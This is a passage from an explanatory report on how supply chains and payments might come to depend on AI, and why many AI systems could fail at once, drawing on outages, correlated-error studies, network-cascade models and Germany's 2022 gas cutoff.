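Healthcare uses AI slightly more than the rest of the economy. Kent Applied's table shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI in early October 2026. That figure includes doctors' offices, nursing homes and child care, and a doctor who dictates notes to an AI does not depend on it for supplies such as insulin.

Drug factories must validate their production processes and show them to regulators, which discourages them from letting an AI model change a process during production. Drug wholesalers, like food wholesalers, have been slow to adopt AI. Pharmacies need software to receive prescriptions, check stock and claim payment from insurers, but most of it follows fixed rules. Here too, AI can advise by helping to predict shortages and plan stocks. A long computer outage could still keep medicine from patients, but in 2026 the failed system would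 most likely not be AI.

### Payments

When a customer pays by card, the card network sends the request to the customer's bank. The bank uses fixed rules to check the balance and spending limit, and a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the purchase is to be fraudulent. If the estimate is too high, the bank refuses the payment. All this takes a second or two, and clerks could not do it that fast for every customer.

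People therefore can't take over the fraud check, but the bank has an automatic fallback. It can approve payments by simpler rules, such as refusing large purchases in unfamiliar places, and accept more fraud until the model is working again. This fallback keeps payments at the middle level of dependence, although a strict reading would put the fraud check at the deepest level. A model that wrongly blocked honest customers would be harder to catch than one that stopped working. The rest of the chain, including the terminals, networks and account databases, runs on ordinary software, and customers can't pay by card if any of it fails.

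### Five interruptions that AI did not cause

Five recent cases show how problems with a computer service can disrupt the supply of goods. Space weather, a full disk and criminals caused these problems, and none was a failure of AI.

The solar storm of 10–12 May 2024 struck at the peak of planting in the American Midwest. Charged particles in the upper atmosphere disturbed the satellite signals that tractors use to steer. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025) reports that positions were wrong by hundreds of feet, for up to two days in some regions. John Deere, the manufacturer, describes the problem as one with older receivers in *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*. According to Michigan Farm News' *Will the May 10 GPS outage affect farm profitability?*, some farmers stopped work, while others steered by eye and used row markers, which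 are arms on the planter that scratch a line in the soil to guide the next pass.

Not everyone could do that. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* explains that GPS made the markers unnecessary, and that planters without them could be built much wider. The wider machines saved time but left farmers without a manual method when GPS failed. Terry Griffin, an economist at Kansas State University, put the national loss at $500 million, a figure he calls conservative. The estimate is based on the cost of planting corn late, and nobody counted actual losses farm by farm. Shoppers would not have noticed at the time, because corn planted in May doesn't reach them until after the harvest.

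In August 2023, the servers that process Toyota's parts orders ran out of disk space during maintenance and stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way, according to the company's statement in Car Throttle's *Toyota's Recent Factory Shutdowns Caused By "Insufficient Disk Space" On Servers*. All 14 of Toyota's assembly plants in Japan, which make about a third of its cars worldwide, stood idle for a day. The Car Guide's *Glitch Halts All Toyota Factories in Japan* explains that Toyota keeps few parts in stock and has them delivered in small batches as needed. The company therefore had almost no buffer against a break in ordering. The plants restarted the next day, after staff had moved the data to a larger server. A bakery that orders its flour in the same way could stop just as quickly.

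A cyberattack hit the Co-op, a British grocery chain with about 2,300 shops, in April 2025. Computer Weekly's *Co-op declares cyber attack damage cost it £206m* (2025) reports that customers found empty shelves for weeks. Co-op News' *Co-op Group says cyber attack cost £206m in lost sales* reports that the attack also caused payment problems. The group lost £206 million in sales, a little under 4% of its revenue for the half-year.

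Two months later, attackers broke into the computer systems of United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods. UNFI shut down its systems to limit the damage, and some Whole Foods shops had bare shelves and freezers. The company restored its main ordering platform within 10 days (Distribution Strategy Group, *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025) and was working at normal capacity within three weeks (CyberScoop, 2025). UNFI estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales, about 5% of a normal quarter.

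The longest interruption was at Asahi, Japan's largest brewer. On 29 September 2025, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, disabled its order and shipping systems. The brewing equipment was unharmed, but many breweries stopped because Asahi could not process or ship orders, according to Drinks Intel. Two days later, staff began taking orders by hand, using visits, telephone calls and fax machines. All six breweries were running again by mid-October, at first making only the best-selling beer. Bars and shops ran short for a time. *Asahi sets systems recovery timeline* (Best, 2025) reports that staff were still processing orders by hand in late November. The company did not expect its logistics to recover until February 2026.

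Taking orders by fax worked better than one might expect. Asahi's beer sales in October were over 90% of those a year earlier, according to *Asahi beer sales recover partially after cyberattack halted shipments* (Mathieu, 2025). *Japan: Asahi needs at least two more months to restore logistics* (inside.beer, 2025) reports that sales across the group's main drinks and food businesses fell by 10% to 40%. However, Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying in November that shipments were at just 10% of normal, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The sales figures are probably the better guide, though they may include beer that had left the brewery before the attack.

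At Toyota and Asahi, the machines could still run, but staff had lost the information about what to make and where to send it. The imagined mill has the same problem when its AI fails but its rollers still turn. Because AI increasingly produces this kind of information, these cases give a fair idea of the first day of an AI failure, though not of the scale of a wider one. The harm to customers was limited because Co-op shoppers could go to another supermarket and bars without Asahi could serve a rival's beer. They would have had no alternative if the rivals had stopped too.

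### Signs that assistance has become dependence

Adoption figures can rise for years and still not show when a sector can no longer operate without AI. Three facts about a workplace would be more informative.

The clearest sign of dependence on AI is that no staffed manual alternative exists. A written procedure is not enough, because the people on shift have to be able to carry it out. Asahi could take orders by fax because it still employed people who knew its products and customers. A firm that had handed ordering to AI years before might have no staff who could process the faxes. Where the work is too fast for people, as in fraud checks, the equivalent sign is that no simpler automatic system is ready to take over.

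A fallback that nobody has used lately may also not work. When Toyota tried to switch to its backup, it found that the backup had the same fault as the main system. A useful drill would keep the AI off long enough to use up the plans it had already made, which might take several days in a bakery. The drill would also measure how much the staff could produce without the AI. This is the fallback share *f* in the flour formula, which can only be guessed without a drill.

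The third sign is equipment that people cannot operate by hand, such as a valve without a handle, a vehicle without a steering wheel or a planter without row markers. This sign is the easiest to check because an inspector can see it. It is also the slowest to reverse, because a company may keep a machine for decades, while retraining a worker takes weeks or months.

Any one of these signs at a single essential step can be enough to show dependence. By this test, the wide planters had become dependent on satellite guidance by May 2024, although no AI was involved. A supermarket that uses AI in every department but practises ordering without it is not yet dependent on AI. The Census Bureau could learn a good deal by asking businesses in its survey how much of their normal output they could deliver tomorrow if their AI systems stopped tonight.

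## Why might many AI systems fail at the same time?

A bakery that can't run without its AI ordering system could rent a second one from another supplier as a backup, but the backup helps only if it still works when the first is down. Systems from rival suppliers may run in the same building, draw power from the same substation, send data through the same network company, or be trained on much the same text. Any of these can cause both systems to fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

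### What a small overlap does

Suppose an AI service is down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If a second service is just as reliable and fails independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Both would be down together for about 32 seconds a year, too little to disrupt a bakery.

Now suppose that 10% of each service's downtime comes from causes that stop both. Ten percent of 8.8 hours is about 53 minutes, so a fairly small overlap has made the joint downtime about 100 times longer. Engineers call this calculation the *beta-factor model*, and they developed it in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear plants. If *Q* is the share of time that each service is down, and *β* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, both are down for a share of

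*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

of the time. The second term covers pure coincidence and adds only about 26 seconds a year here. A third supplier exposed to the same common causes would cut those 26 seconds to almost nothing and leave the 53 minutes as they were. Making every service ten times more reliable would help more, since it would reduce the joint downtime to about five minutes if *β* stayed the same.

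The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always stops every copy, but two services may share a data centre that a third does not use. The 10% figure is only an illustration. Estimating *β* for AI services would take a long record of joint failures, and there have been few so far.

### Buildings, power and networks

Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres that take years to build and use as much electricity as a town. Demand for these data centres has grown faster than companies can build them, so some rent from their rivals. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, whose AI business makes the rival chatbot Grok. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) puts the site's capacity at over 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts.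 The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Two competing AI companies can therefore depend on sites that one of them owns.

A power fault at one site can disrupt services over a wide area. On 20 October 2026, a fault at a London data centre affected 38 of Google's cloud services, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). It disrupted banking apps, delivery services and video links to courts, and customers of the online bank Revolut had trouble paying by card across Europe. The services that failed were ordinary software, but an AI model running in the same part of the building would have lost power too.

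Most firms that use AI rent computing from a cloud provider, the largest of which is Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a failure in its northern Virginia region that lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day. The failure started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

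AWS kept several copies of a program that updates the database's entry in the internet's address book, so that one could carry on if another failed, but these copies helped to cause the failure. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as part of a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) calls this fault a race condition, which means that the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The database still worked, but other programs couldn't find it. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

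AI services have the same weakness. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had an outage that its models did not cause. One of its infrastructure providers was doing routine network maintenance when the provider's software extended the work to extra devices, which removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a whole region. According to OpenAI (2026), its services recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then switched on in more regions and blocked traffic again. Full recovery took almost seven hours.

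### The outages of 3 September 2026

Three competing AI services failed on the same Thursday morning in September 2026. Anthropic reported errors in three of its most advanced models at 6:23 am Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), went down at about 6:30.

At about 7:43, a "routing error" began blocking some users from ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI applied a fix at about 8:17 but later recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude and Grok also failed, and had recovered by 9:16 and 10:05 respectively. OpenAI closed its incident at 9:15 according to ITPro, but at 9:55 according to the copy of OpenAI's log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Downdetector, a site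 that collects fault reports, received more than 340,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but did not name them or explain what had broken (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem but did not say whether it was the Memphis outage. The Memphis outage was probably the cause, since Anthropic rents computing there and its service failed within minutes of Grok. Anthropic also uses data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could explain why some of its models kept working.

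A fault in Memphis does not explain ChatGPT's outage. Some people suspected Cloudflare, a network company that many websites use, but Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also reported no cloud outages that day.

Some people on the social network X suggested that users who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is unproven. The timing fits, because ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others, and a surge of users can expose a previously harmless fault. But OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a surge. Its traffic figures for that morning could settle the question.

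Xinhua reported the next day that no public information confirmed a common cause, and International Business Times complained that none of the companies had explained its failure in detail. OpenAI has since published a write-up of its own incident.

Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's outage that morning. Suppose, for illustration, that each service is down 1% of the time, in outages of two hours. ChatGPT would then have about 44 outages a year, and a given three-hour outage at another service would have about a 2.5% chance of overlapping one of them. Since other large services also fail several times a year, such an overlap should happen now and then. But if all three services failed independently, each at the same 1% rate, they would all be down together for only about 32 seconds a year on average. The morning's outages are therefore fairly good evidence that Claude and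 Grok share a weakness, but poor evidence that ChatGPT shares it.

### Updates sent to everyone at once

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers running its protection software. The file contained a rule that needed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of a list in memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to delete the bad file by hand on each one.

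Fewer than 1% of Windows computers were affected, but they included machines at hospitals, banks and airlines, which buy this kind of protection because their work is important. Customers could delay new versions of the program but not the data files, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly to keep up with new attacks.

CrowdStrike's failure was in ordinary software, and OpenAI had a smaller failure of the same kind on 25 July 2026, two days after its network trouble. OpenAI (2026) explains that a new configuration did not match the version of an internal service already in use, so people could not log in and many requests failed. The fault affected ChatGPT, Codex and the API that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. Engineers restored the old configuration within an hour and tried to block the new one, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system. About an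 hour and a half later, an automatic process installed the bad configuration again.

These updates failed visibly, but a supplier can also replace a model with a newer version that runs normally and handles some customers' work differently. If a hundred bakeries use that model to work out flour orders from their sales figures, all hundred might order too little on the same night, and none would see an error message.

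### The failures of November 2026

If many operators rush to install updates at the same time, their systems could fail together, much as they could if they all installed the same update. Some officials and executives blamed such a rush for a series of failures in November 2026, though none of those failures involved AI running the supply of goods.

On 12 and 13 November, an outage at Microsoft interrupted email and other office services for about a day. CityNews reports that it reached 74 countries and territories. On the 13th, a fault in an air traffic network halted departing flights across the United States, and on the 16th a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments at several American banks. On the 17th, Apple's App Store, the hotel group Marriott's website and a classified network at the National Security Agency all had problems.

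The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that the organisations gave different causes for their outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update, and the NSA routine maintenance. They and the government said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and Microsoft added that AI agents had not caused its outage.

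Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, did suggest a looser connection. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to repair them. Clayton said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back up after these repairs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AI tools find flaws so quickly that the company has to install fixes at once, with less testing than before (Barmann, 2026, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*). Companies also used to save such work for weekend nights, when a mistake would disturb fewer people.

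Waiting to install software updates has become more dangerous because attackers now have AI. *‘It’s not fine’*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports a warning from Google that attackers use AI to scan new updates, work out which flaw each one repairs, and build an attack on anyone who has not installed it. Once a fix is published, organisations therefore have to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Thousands of organisations run the same old code, so they all have to take the same risk in the same few days.

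Hurried patching is a plausible common cause of only some of the listed failures. Microsoft started installing its faulty fix months earlier and did not say what it was for. JPMorgan and Apple did not say whether a security repair was involved in their failures. The NSA's failure fits this explanation best, but the agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance in its statement.

Alternatively, several unrelated failures may have happened to fall in the same week. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* cites a count by Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, who found that the run of outages was probably the worst since August 2013. Downdetector received nearly 6 million American complaints in the seven days to 16 November, more than in any other week that year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector recorded only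 three major outages over 30 days, when five would be typical.

Random events bunch together more than people expect. If major outages arrive at random at a rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more. Six in one week would happen only about once in 15 years. Marcus Rogers, a cyber security specialist at Purdue University, counted six, but his list and Downdetector's measure different things. The failure of a classified network, for instance, would not appear in Downdetector's tally of public complaints. How surprising the week was depends mostly on which failures one counts.

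The 30-day figure is also evidence against the patching argument. If hurried repairs were already causing many more outages, the month's total should have risen, but it was lower than usual. Coincidence probably explains most of the cluster better. Hurried patching could still cause a real cluster later, because AI is likely to keep finding old flaws for some time.

### Many products, few models

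Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and many others build products on them. A bakery comparing two ordering systems may be comparing two interfaces to the same model. Even a product that uses several models can lose more than one at a time. International Business Times reports that the coding tool Cursor, which offers models from several companies, had trouble on 3 September and blamed the failures of Grok and Claude.

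If a mill and a wholesaler use the same model, they get the same mistakes. A model that misreads a new type of delivery note will do so wherever anyone uses it. Businesses can buy models from different makers and compare their outputs, but this catches mistakes only if the models go wrong in different ways. Software engineers were arguing about this problem in the 1980s.

### Programs that failed together

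In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to one another. The programs all run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails once in a thousand cases, and they fail independently, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight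 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have, and in some cases eight failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for this problem.

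The students' programs failed together because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because the students had copied one another. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts were most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault. It also cites work by Hatton, who found that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one even when their failures are not independent. A second program is therefore worth having, but it gives much less protection than the simple multiplication suggests.

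### Models that learned from the same text

Language models have more in common than those students did. Their makers train them on overlapping collections of web pages, books and computer code, and sometimes on text that other models generated. If that material repeats a mistake or leaves something out, many models may end up with the same error or gap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their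 makers and designs were different. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get two models that make many of the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Similarly, some small farms could be refused by every lender if all lenders used language models to assess loans.

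Using one model to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, a model tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. A second AI that reviews a mill's production plan might therefore approve the mistakes it shares with the first, which are the ones that can make many systems fail at once.

Random guessing is an easy standard to exceed, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same ones too. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, which might mean that they shared a misconception or that the official answer was wrong.

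In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. Because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, they estimated how attractive each one was from the other models' choices. After allowing for this, they still found more shared errors than chance would produce. Part of the excess probably comes from questions that are hard for every model, as with the hard parts of the missile program.

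They also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together. Two texts compress well together when they share patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning had almost no relation to shared errors. The link between shared patterns and shared errors is modest and was statistically clear on only four of the ten sets of questions, but it suggests that some pairs of models make better backups than others.

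These results do not show how often AI systems would fail together in a real supply chain. The models were answering test questions, and many of the systems that forecast sales or plan routes are not language models. Shared training data is a likely explanation for the common errors, but Kim and colleagues did not trace the errors to the data. Still, the results are directly relevant to wrong output, the failure that people are slowest to notice. When two systems from different suppliers make the same mistake, there is no disagreement between them, which would probably have led someone to investigate.

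Testing may not reveal beforehand that AI systems will fail together. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for programs that must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written ones fail independently. Joint failures of such programs would be too rare to observe in any practical test. A food distributor could run two AI systems side by side for ten years without seeing both fail at once, and still not know whether they would fail together in a winter unlike any in their training data.

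## How would a failure spread, and why might a restart be hard?

A flaw in a shared AI model could stop a mill and a bank on the same night. The failure could then reach businesses that never used the model but need flour or money. Most failures like this die out after a step or two, because customers find another supplier or use their stocks. Others keep spreading because of how the systems are connected and how hard it is to replace what is missing.

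### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems have complex interactions, in which parts affect one another in ways the designers did not expect and the operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, which means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Sooner or later, several small faults combine to cause an accident. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are common.

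His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

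AI could make the bread chain more like such a plant. A shop with very good forecasts can keep half a day's bread instead of two days', which removes slack. The ordering, milling and routing systems react to one another's output in ways that nobody designed. Perrow argued that unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

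Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both of Perrow's properties, yet have run for long periods with few serious accidents. His theory also gives no probabilities, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. The theory is more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for predicting how often it will occur.

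Perrow warned that safety devices add interactions of their own and can cause accidents, and this warning has held up well in cloud computing. Guo, McDirmid and colleagues examined major cloud outages in their paper *Failure Recovery* and found that automatic recovery often amplified or prolonged them. On leap day in 2012, a bug prevented virtual machines (programs that behave like separate computers) from starting on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recovery system treated the physical servers as faulty, shut them down and moved their virtual machines to healthy servers. The bug moved with them, so the system shut down those servers too. Guo and colleagues conclude that recovery software should sometimes do nothing.

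### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; revised version published in *Nature*, 2010) models two networks that cannot work without each other. Its example is a power grid, whose stations need computers to control them, and a communication network, whose computers need power.

The model pairs every station with one computer. A station works only if its computer works and the station is still connected to the main body of the grid. Likewise, a computer works only if its station works and the computer is still connected to the main body of the communication network. If some stations fail at random, the grid breaks into pieces, and every station outside the largest piece stops, along with its computer. The loss of those computers breaks up the communication network, which stops more computers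 and their stations. The process repeats until there are no further failures or no working stations and computers remain.

If each node (a station or a computer) has an average of *k* links within its own network, a single random network keeps a large connected piece as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial failure. The coupled pair needs more than 2.4554/*k* of its nodes to survive. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, but the pair collapses if it loses more than about 39%.

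The collapse is also abrupt. With four links per node, the equations imply that about 37% of all stations are still working at the end if 38% fail at first, but none are if 40% fail. In the 40% case, the working share falls to 53% in the first round and 43% in the second, then shrinks by only a few percentage points a round, so anyone watching the middle rounds might think the damage had nearly stopped. The share is still 25% after the eleventh round, but four rounds later it is zero.

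Buldyrev and colleagues use a greatly simplified model. It places links at random, gives each node exactly one partner, and makes each node fail the instant its partner does, with no batteries or repairs. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews later work in which some nodes can work without the other network, such as computers with emergency power. The collapse was still abrupt when 80% of nodes depended on the other network, but when only 10% did, the networks shrank gradually as more nodes failed.

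Both papers come from physicists interested in networks in general. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, argue that real power grids fail differently. When a line goes down, its power shifts to all the parallel lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. When a communication node goes down, the substation usually keeps running, but operators can no longer see or control it. Most of these nodes also have batteries. Havlin and colleagues attribute Italy's nationwide blackout of 28 September 2003 to the coupling of its power and communication networks. Korkali and colleagues instead cite reports that communication failures slowed the restoration, which would have made the blackout longer but not wider.

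In simulations of power networks the size of Poland's, with 2,383 nodes, closer coupling between the power and communication networks made the grid more fragile when the loss of a communication node also shut down the equipment it controlled. When communication nodes had batteries that never failed, closer coupling made the grid more robust, because the control centre could adjust supply and demand in time to stop a cascade. The same was true in a more realistic version, in which batteries became more likely to fail as the local blackout grew.

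In an AI-run economy, the effect of an AI failure depends on what each machine does when its AI stops. Connecting a mill to an AI may make it safer overall if simple controllers can keep the rollers turning without the AI, but the mill is more fragile if it stops as soon as the AI does. A long outage can stop even a mill with these controllers, because batteries run down and the AI's last instructions go out of date.

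### What a missing input does to output

In these network models, a node either works or does not, but a bakery that is short of one input can often still make some bread. How much it can make depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing one. At σ = 0 nothing can replace it, just as a second lock cannot replace a lost key. At σ = 1 replacement is fairly easy.

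The constant-elasticity production function turns this into a figure for output. If all other inputs stay as they were,

*Y* = (*ax*<sup>*m*</sup> + 1 − *a*)<sup>1/*m*</sup>, where *m* = 1 − 1/σ.

*Y* is output as a share of normal, *a* is AI's share of all inputs by value, and *x* is the share of the AI that still works. Suppose AI makes up 5% of inputs and 90% of it fails, so *a* is 0.05 and *x* is 0.1. At σ = 0.5, *m* is −1 and output is 1/(0.05/0.1 + 0.95), or 69% of normal, a fall of 31%. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *x*<sup>*a*</sup>, and output falls by 11%. If nothing can replace the AI, output falls by 90%, however small AI's share of inputs was.

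| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 20% of the AI fails | Output lost if 90% of the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 88% |
| 0 | 20% | 90% |

A very low elasticity substantially reduces the damage only when the loss is small. Raising the elasticity (σ) from 0 to 0.05 cuts the damage by more than half when 20% of the AI is lost, but by only two percentage points when 90% is lost.

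The 11% figure is also what Hulten's theorem would suggest. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to that industry's sales relative to GDP. By this rule, a supermarket chain and an electricity industry with equal sales matter equally, which is reasonable for a small disturbance but not for a blackout.

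David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's result to larger changes in a 2019 paper. When an input is hard to replace, its share of spending rises as it becomes scarce, so each further loss does more damage. Allowing for this almost tripled their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output. Low spending on AI is therefore poor evidence that an economy could manage without it.

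In a 2022 paper, Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc found that supply networks can also collapse abruptly. In their model, a firm needs several essential inputs, can buy each from more than one supplier, and stops producing if even one input is unavailable. For example, every firm might need two inputs and have two possible suppliers for each. In a very long supply chain, if each link between a firm and a supplier has an 85% chance of working, about 86% of firms can produce. If that chance drops to 84%, failures spread until no firm can produce.

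Firms can pay to make their supply links more reliable, but they have little reason to consider the benefit to customers further down the chain. Elliott, Golub and Leduc show that this can leave a network so fragile that a slight weakening of all its links would make it collapse. An outage at a widely used AI ordering service could cause such a weakening. The model is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that a firm must stop as soon as it runs out of any one input.

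### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022, Germany lost the Russian gas that had made up about 55% of its gas supply, and many people thought it could not be replaced. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations forecast that a cutoff would reduce output by 6% to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that it could destroy the country's prosperity. Many feared a cascade in which glassworks would close for lack of gas, drug makers would run out of bottles, and hospitals would run out of medicine.

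Moll, Schularick and Zachmann look back on this debate in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). They and several colleagues had forecast a loss of only 1% to 3%. Russia cut its gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. German GDP still grew by nearly 2% that year, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

From July 2022 to March 2023, the missing Russian gas amounted to 41% of Germany's usual consumption. Extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States made up 33 percentage points of that, and Germans used 20% less gas, which left some to store. Factories cut their use by 26%. Production fell by almost 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in other industries. A country can import ammonia, for example, instead of using gas to make it. Moll and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial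 cascade.

They were judging a debate they had taken part in. GDP also understates the harm to households, whose real wages fell sharply as prices rose. Even so, output did not collapse, and the forecasts of a 12% loss were clearly wrong. Anyone who predicts that losing AI would make a whole economy collapse has to explain why people would not adapt as the Germans did.

One reason is the size of the loss. In the simple version of their model, Moll and colleagues set gas at 1% of inputs and the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs at 0.05, so a 20% drop in gas lowers output by 2.7%. With the same elasticity and a 90% drop, the formula gives a loss of 87%. Germany's experience did not test the 87% figure, because Norwegian and American gas kept the shortage small.

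Those suppliers could help because the cutoff had not affected their gas fields. Moll and colleagues note that an economy can usually replace an input more easily than any one factory can, because customers switch to factories that do not need it. A common-cause failure of AI would weaken this protection, since the rival bakery and the foreign supplier might lose their AI too.

### Substitution over hours and over months

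Germany also had time to adapt. A glassmaker probably cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm did so over a longer period. Substitution tends to become easier with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle, after a rule in chemistry. During the first night of an AI outage, a wholesaler can use only the staff, telephones and paper records it already has. Over several months, it could hire planners, simplify its product range and install older software.

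In the table's terms, σ might be 0.05 in the first days and 0.5 a year later, but these are guesses because nobody has measured the elasticity for AI. With these values and 90% of the AI still down, output would be 12% of normal in the first days and 69% after a year. A population could live on 69% of normal output for a long time, as long as the missing part was not mostly food or medicine. To reach that stage, people would need their stocks to last through the first weeks.

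Stocks run down after a failure while substitution improves, so the worst moment may come some time later. Germany's gas supply shows how much stocks can help. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian deliveries had stopped at the end of March 2022, five months earlier than they did, storage would still have been about 25% full after the following winter, compared with the actual 65%. The cutoff would have come at the start of the warm season, when demand is low, and Germany would have had half a year to prepare for winter, whereas a shop with half a day's bread would have only a few hours before it ran out.

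### Starting a power grid from nothing

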